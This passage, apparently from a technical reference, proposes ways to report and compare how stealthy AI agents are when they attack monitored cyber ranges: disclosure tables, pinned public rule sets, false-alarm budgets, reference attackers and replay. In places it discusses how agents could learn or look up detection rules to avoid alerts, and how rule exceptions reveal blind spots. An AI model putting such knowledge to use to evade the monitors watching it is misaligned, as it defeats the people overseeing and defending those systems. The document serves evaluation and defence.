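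MITRE's conventions change too often to support comparisons between years. Shen and colleagues found that the detection categories, marks and metrics all changed between rounds, and MITRE (2025) describes rebalancing the latest detection test towards alerts that give analysts more useful context. Poireault (2026), in *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program*, reports that CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Sophos have joined an alternative programme run by the British testing company SE Labs.

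The Austrian testing company AV-Comparatives (2026) runs products in detection-only mode, separates immediate alerts from telemetry that an analyst would have to investigate, and includes scenarios of harmless administrative work. These are good practices for stealth tests as well. But AV-Comparatives names only the products that pass, so its published results are a favourable sample for estimating how well products detect attacks.

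### A disclosure list

The table lists what assessors should disclose alongside a stealth result. The middle column gives example entries for the invented ten-action run under the settings that produced no alerts, with some further details invented for the example. The last column shows which items have a precedent.

| Item | Entry for the ten-action run | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Product and version | An open-source SIEM, version 4.2, with sensors on all but one server | Balassone and colleagues, for some tools |
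| Rule repository and commit | A public repository at commit 3f9a1c2 | Holm and Helgeson name the repository; the commit is this reference's proposal |
| Identifiers of enabled rules | List attached; all 400 rules except one critical rule | Prinos and Brush, for two rules |
| Alert threshold | High and critical only | Holm and Helgeson |
| Exceptions, with reasons | One, for an administration tool that causes daily false alarms on the network the settings came from | This reference's proposal |
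| Suppression | None | Prinos and Brush, for the product's hourly limit |
| Detection-only or blocking | Detection-only | AV-Comparatives; Kern and colleagues |
| Who tuned the rules, and whether they had seen the attack | A range engineer who had watched a rehearsal | MITRE marks changes made during the test |
| Benign baseline | None | AV-Comparatives and MITRE include harmless activity |
| False alarms per day | Unknown | This reference's proposal; MITRE counts them per test |
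| How alerts were matched to actions | By hand, from the agent's command log | Kern and colleagues; Prinos and Brush |

The result itself should include what happened to all ten actions. The network didn't record one of them, three matched no active rule, and the threshold or the exception suppressed alerts for the other six.

The first three items let another team rebuild the rule set. A commit identifies one exact state of a version-controlled repository. It is safer than a download date because a project can publish several changes in a day. Enabled rules should be listed by identifier, not title, because titles can be similar and rule authors sometimes change them.

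A report is also more useful if it explains why a protection was off. Prinos and Brush list the Defender protections they left out, with reasons. They excluded Credential Guard because the virtual machines didn't meet its hardware requirements, and browser filtering because no one was browsing the web in the lab. Readers can then decide whether each omission matters for the attack they care about.

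Thresholds, exceptions and suppression should be listed separately because any one of them can hide the same alert. The reason for an exception matters as much as its wording because it shows whether the exception came from a working network or was added to silence alerts about the agent.

For suppression, assessors should report the time window, any limit on the number of alerts, and whether the system stores the hidden matches. They should include limits set by the vendor, such as the hourly limit in Defender's event table.

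Reports should list the mode of each component, because many products are not simply "blocking" or "detection-only". For example, Prinos and Brush could set most Defender policies to block, log without blocking, or stay off, while a separate automatic system operated independently.

The most worrying entry in the filled-in list is the one about the rehearsal. The engineer switched off a critical rule after seeing what the agent would do, perhaps for a good reason, which makes the final run weak evidence of how the original rules would have performed. MITRE's configuration changes have the opposite effect on detection, because vendors who have seen an attack change their products to detect more of it. In both cases, the report should give results for the settings in place before anyone had seen the attack.

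The baseline entry should give the baseline's length, the number of machines, and whether the activity came from real or simulated users. A short baseline can make a rule set seem to raise fewer false alarms than it does. If there were none in D days and false alarms occur independently, the true average could plausibly be as high as 3/D a day (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval). This is about 0.4 a day for a week and about 0.1 for a month. If false alarms come in rare bursts, they aren't independent, and the true average could be higher than this limit.

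Matching also needs explaining, because an alert that happens to occur near an attacker's action may have nothing to do with it. Suppose unrelated alerts arrive on a machine at random, at an average rate of r per second, and the assessor accepts any alert within w seconds before or after an action. The chance of at least one accidental match is:

```
P(accidental match) = 1 − e^(−2 × w × r)
```

With one unrelated alert an hour and a matching window of five minutes either side of an attacker's action, the chance that the action matches an unrelated alert is 15%. With one every five seconds, it is almost 100%. An assessor can check for these chance matches by shifting the times in the attacker's log by a random amount and matching again. If most actions still have a matching alert, the original matches are weak evidence of detection.

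Kern and colleagues matched alerts to attacks by hand. They rated each alert on a five-point scale from certainly harmless to certainly an attack and counted the two lowest ratings as false alarms. They also assumed that everything from the attackers' starting machine was part of the attack. For future contests, they want a structured, timestamped log of every attacker action so that matching depends less on judgement.

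The report should also define what counts as one action, because the detection rate depends on it. Shen and colleagues report that CrowdStrike claimed 100% detection across the 20 steps of a 2020 evaluation. Those steps contained 174 smaller ones. The product missed 22 of these and raised no alarm for another 88, so it raised an alarm for only 37%.

An assessor can get most of the full list by exporting the product's configuration. The benign baseline and the matching take the most work. An assessor who lacks the resources for a baseline should say so and mark the false-alarm entry as unknown, as in the example.

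### Running a pinned public rule set beside the local one

Disclosure explains why two results might differ, but it doesn't put them on the same scale. This reference proposes four methods for doing that, described in this and the next three subsections, although existing tests already use parts of them.

The easiest way to make stealth results comparable is for a study to keep its usual rules and also run a public rule set, pinned to a particular commit, over the same telemetry. SigmaHQ's repository is an obvious candidate because assessors can convert its rules for many systems. Elastic also publishes lists of its prebuilt rules for older versions of its product.

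Suppose two invented studies each test an agent that takes ten actions:

| Study | Actions that raise an alert under local rules | Actions that raise an alert under the pinned set |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 6 |
| Second | 5 | 6 |

The first agent looks much stealthier than the second under the local rules, but no different under the pinned set. The most likely explanation is that the first study's local rules were weaker or more heavily tuned. If the pinned set had caught six actions in one study and two in the other, the difference might have come from the agents, their tasks or the telemetry.

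Before comparing results, the assessors should check what each range logs. If only one range logs network connections, the pinned rules will have more chances to raise alerts there. The assessors should agree on the log sources that both ranges have, drop the rules that need anything else, and confirm that each remaining rule fires on a known event in both systems. They should also use the same conversion software, and publish alerts by severity so that readers can apply their own threshold.

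A common rule set will become outdated, because about half of the rules in the main public repositories change at some point and a set pinned today will contain nothing about techniques that appear next year. But if the set were updated continuously, studies done at different times would no longer be comparable. A reasonable compromise is to pin a new version once a year and run the old and new versions over the same recordings. If the old set catches 40% of the recorded actions and the new one 50%, readers will know that a ten-point rise between studies could come from the update alone. Subtracting ten points from every later result could still mislead, because the update might raise detection more for some agents than for others.

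The more serious objection is that no organisation runs a standard rule set exactly as published, so an agent that evades it might not evade a real security team. That is a good reason to keep the local result. The pinned set is meant only to show whether two studies disagree because of their rules, and assessors should not present it as a test of how well a typical company is defended.

Agents could also learn to avoid triggering the standard rule set if developers train or select them on it. A low alert count would then reflect familiarity with those rules. Comparing the pinned result with the result from a local rule set that the developers have never seen would help reveal this.

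### Reporting several operating points

A study can also report results for the same attack with every rule on, with the vendor's default rules, and with a tuned rule set. If an agent raises no alerts even with every rule on, its result doesn't depend on the tuning. If it raises alerts in the first two settings but not the third, the tuning explains the lack of alerts.

Testing at three settings can also reveal differences between agents that look identical at one. Suppose the tuned rules miss everything two agents do, but with every rule on, 60% of one agent's actions trigger alerts and only 20% of the other's do. The second agent is quieter by that measure, but a study that reported only the tuned result would score them equally.

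Each setting needs a definition. "Defaults" should mean what a customer gets immediately after installation, even if no rules are active. If the maker recommends a starter set of rules, the assessor can report that separately.

Vendors might not give testers the default versions of their products. Exabeam, a security vendor, describes a "MITRE Mode", a version of a product that its vendor has tuned for the evaluation, and suggests testing off-the-shelf versions bought from a reseller instead. This is the opinion of a company in the market, but testers could easily adopt the suggestion in stealth tests.

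The people who produce the tuned version should see only the benign baseline. Otherwise they may add rules for the attack or remove rules that it triggers. To measure how much the product could detect if its rule writers had full knowledge of the attack, an assessor can add a clearly labelled fourth setting. StealthCup's custom rules belong in that setting, because the organisers wrote them after testing the attacks they had planned for.

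If a commercial product doesn't let customers turn on every rule, the assessor can use the most and least sensitive settings it offers. In Defender, setting policies to log without blocking would come fairly close to the "every rule on" setting, but some policies don't support a log-only mode.

One set of attack recordings is enough for all three settings if the product never blocks anything and the agent can't see the alerts, because changing the rules would not have changed what the agent did.

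### Fixing a false-alarm budget

Two teams can both use "tuned" rules and still accept very different numbers of false alarms. A shared false-alarm budget removes that difference. Each team makes its rules as sensitive as possible without exceeding, say, ten false alarms a day on the benign baseline, then freezes the settings and runs the rules on the attack. Both teams then report detection rates at the same false-alarm limit.

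The ten-action run can illustrate this if we invent a baseline for it. Suppose seven different rules matched the seven actions. The critical rule raises no false alarms, the medium rules raise 2 and 4 a day, the high rules 6 and 12, and the low rules 40 and 150. All the other rules raise none and can stay on. The assessor removes the threshold and the exception, then adds rules in order, starting with those that raise the fewest false alarms:

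| Budget per day | False alarms used | Actions that raise an alert |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 3 |
| 25 | 24 | 5 |
| 100 | 64 | 6 |
| 250 | 214 | 7 |

The method used to choose rules also affects how many actions are caught. With a budget of 18, adding the quietest rules first catches four actions. Adding rules in order of severity uses the whole budget on the critical rule and the two high-severity rules, and catches three. Studies with the same budget should therefore also use the same selection method.

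With a budget, readers can also see how many detections an exception loses. If the two high rules raise false alarms only because of the administration tool, an exception for it removes 18 false alarms a day but hides both of the agent's high-severity actions. With a budget of 25, removing those alarms doesn't leave enough room to switch on either of the low rules, so the exception cuts the number of detected actions from five to three.

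Studies should state their false-alarm budget per 100 machines, because ten false alarms a day is a much higher rate on a range of eight machines than on a network of 8,000. Better still, all studies should use the same recorded baseline. A shared baseline only works if the ranges collect similar telemetry, and assessors would need to remove personal information before releasing recordings of real users.

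An easy baseline can still distort the result. If no simulated user runs administration tools, every rule about those tools fits within the budget, and an agent that relies on them will look noisier than it would on a working network.

### Running a reference attacker

A reference attacker is a fixed, scripted attack that every study runs under the same settings as its agent. It shows how sensitive each study's monitoring is, much as a laboratory measures a known sample alongside an unknown one.

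Suppose an agent triggers alerts on 20% of its actions in one study, and a script triggers them on 30%. In another study, the agent triggers alerts on 50% and the script on 90%. Relative to the script, the second agent did better, because its alert rate was 56% of the script's, compared with 67% for the first agent. The first agent's alert rate was lower, but the monitoring in its study also caught far less of the script.

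These ratios are only a rough guide. The rules might catch the script's techniques well and the agent's badly, and a script that raises alerts for 0% or 100% of its actions gives almost no information about how the studies differ. Using one noisy script and one quieter one would reduce this problem. Assessors should publish the raw percentages with any ratio.

The script must start from the same machine and account each time, since Caldera's alert count changed greatly with its starting position. Running the script before and after the agent also helps with commercial products, whose behaviour can change during a test.

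Vendors can learn to recognise a widely known reference attack. Exabeam says that during MITRE's 2023 evaluation, many vendors added a leaked version of the testing tool to their threat intelligence. A product updated this way may detect the reference script because it recognises the file, but miss an unfamiliar agent doing the same things. The monitoring would then look more sensitive than it is, and the agent would look stealthier by comparison. An independent body could keep some scripts private and run them for assessors, or change the files regularly while keeping the actions the same.

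An assessor who can make only one addition to a test should probably start with the pinned rule set, because it needs no new attack. The reference attacker is more useful when the rules are secret, since it doesn't require anyone to read them.

### Replaying a finished attack

Replay makes several of these comparisons possible after the agent has stopped. It works best in this order:

1. **Store the evidence.** Keep the raw events, any captured network traffic and a timestamped log of the agent's actions somewhere the agent can't reach.
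2. **Reproduce the original result.** Run the stored events through the original rules and settings. If the alerts differ from the live ones, find out why before changing anything.
3. **Prepare the new rules.** Translate their field names and check that each rule fires on a known event.
4. **Preserve the original times.** A rule that looks for ten failed logins in a minute will give the wrong answer if the system treats a day's events as arriving together.
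5. **Run the attack and the benign baseline.** The same settings should process both, so that the new detection rate comes with a false-alarm rate.
6. **Match alerts to actions.** Use the method from the original study, and record whether each action was missing from the telemetry, matched no rule, had its alert silenced or raised an alert.

Some recordings are much more useful than others for testing new detection rules. Kern and colleagues released full captures of StealthCup's network traffic, along with host logs, alerts, and the default and custom configurations. Researchers can test new network rules on any of that traffic that wasn't encrypted. Host logs are more limited, because a rule can use only the details that the logging software saved. A table of alerts from a commercial EDR product is even more limited, because the product may have discarded events that raised no alert or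 merged several events into one.

The main limit of replay is that the recorded agent can't react to the new settings. Suppose a replay shows that a stricter rule would have blocked the agent's third action and raised alerts on its fifth and eighth. Those later alerts may mean very little, because after the block the agent might have stopped, tried something quieter, or made many noisy attempts to get past it.

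The replayed result therefore holds only up to the first point where the agent would have noticed a difference. If the product wouldn't have blocked anything and the agent couldn't see the alerts or any response to them, the result holds for the whole run. StealthCup's recordings don't meet the second condition, because the teams had a dashboard.

Blocking in the original run can also leave little telemetry to replay, because the attack ends early, like some of NodeZero's. Studies should report interrupted runs separately and state where each one stopped.

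Assessors can check how much these limits matter by repeating a few attacks live under the new settings. If the live and replayed results are close, replay is probably good enough for the rest. If they differ a lot, the agent is responding to its surroundings and the study needs more live runs.

### When assessors can't publish the rules

Publishing detection content could help attackers, and future AI models might learn the rules from their training data, but the risk depends on the item. Sigma's rules are already public, so naming the commit reveals little. A live organisation's exceptions are much more sensitive, because an intruder could use them to learn which programs and accounts the rules ignore. On a cyber range the exempted accounts are usually fictional, so the assessor can often publish the full list of exceptions.

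If the content is sensitive, an assessor can publish a hash of the file, which is a short fingerprint calculated by software. Changing even one character of the file produces a different hash. Readers can't recover the rules from the hash, but an auditor who later receives the file can confirm that it is the one the study used. If the file is a short list of exceptions, someone could guess likely entries and compare their hashes, so the assessor should add a long random value to the file before calculating the hash and keep that value secret.

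Summary counts help readers interpret the result better than a hash, which only proves that a file hasn't changed. The assessor can publish how many rules cover each technique, how many have each severity, and how many exceptions apply to programs, accounts or machines. These counts can reveal too much if they show that a live organisation has no rule for a particular technique. In that case it would be safer to report counts for broader groups.

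The most informative option is trusted re-running, in which an independent body holds the confidential rules, runs other researchers' telemetry through them and returns only the results. The body should limit repeated requests, because someone who submits thousands of slightly different recordings might work out what the rules look for.

Hiding the rules also reduces the chance that a model has learned them, but assessors can test for this directly by comparing how often the agent triggers public and unpublished rules that cover the same behaviours. If it triggers the public rules much less often, it may have learned them, although the unpublished rules might be better. Assessors should also record whether the agent had internet access, since it could look up public rules during the attack.

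Detection rules are harder to report for commercial products, because the vendor may withhold them even from the assessor. Outside researchers can't repeat the part of StealthCup that used two unnamed commercial products. If the licence allows it, an assessor should at least publish the product's version, its settings and the time of its last rule update.

Vendors could disclose more without releasing their rules by stating which detection strategies from MITRE's public catalogue their active rules implement, along with the catalogue version. These strategies are general descriptions of behaviour to look for. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) lists 691 of them for enterprise systems. DET0520, for example, covers the clearing of log files on Linux and macOS. Readers would then know whether the product had a rule for the kind of thing the agent did, but not how well the rule worked.

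A vendor could also run the assessor's telemetry through its own rules. Because the vendor has an interest in the result, the assessor should mix in recorded attacks and harmless activity without telling the vendor which is which. If the vendor also reports alerts for nearly all the harmless recordings, its detection rate for the agent deserves little weight.
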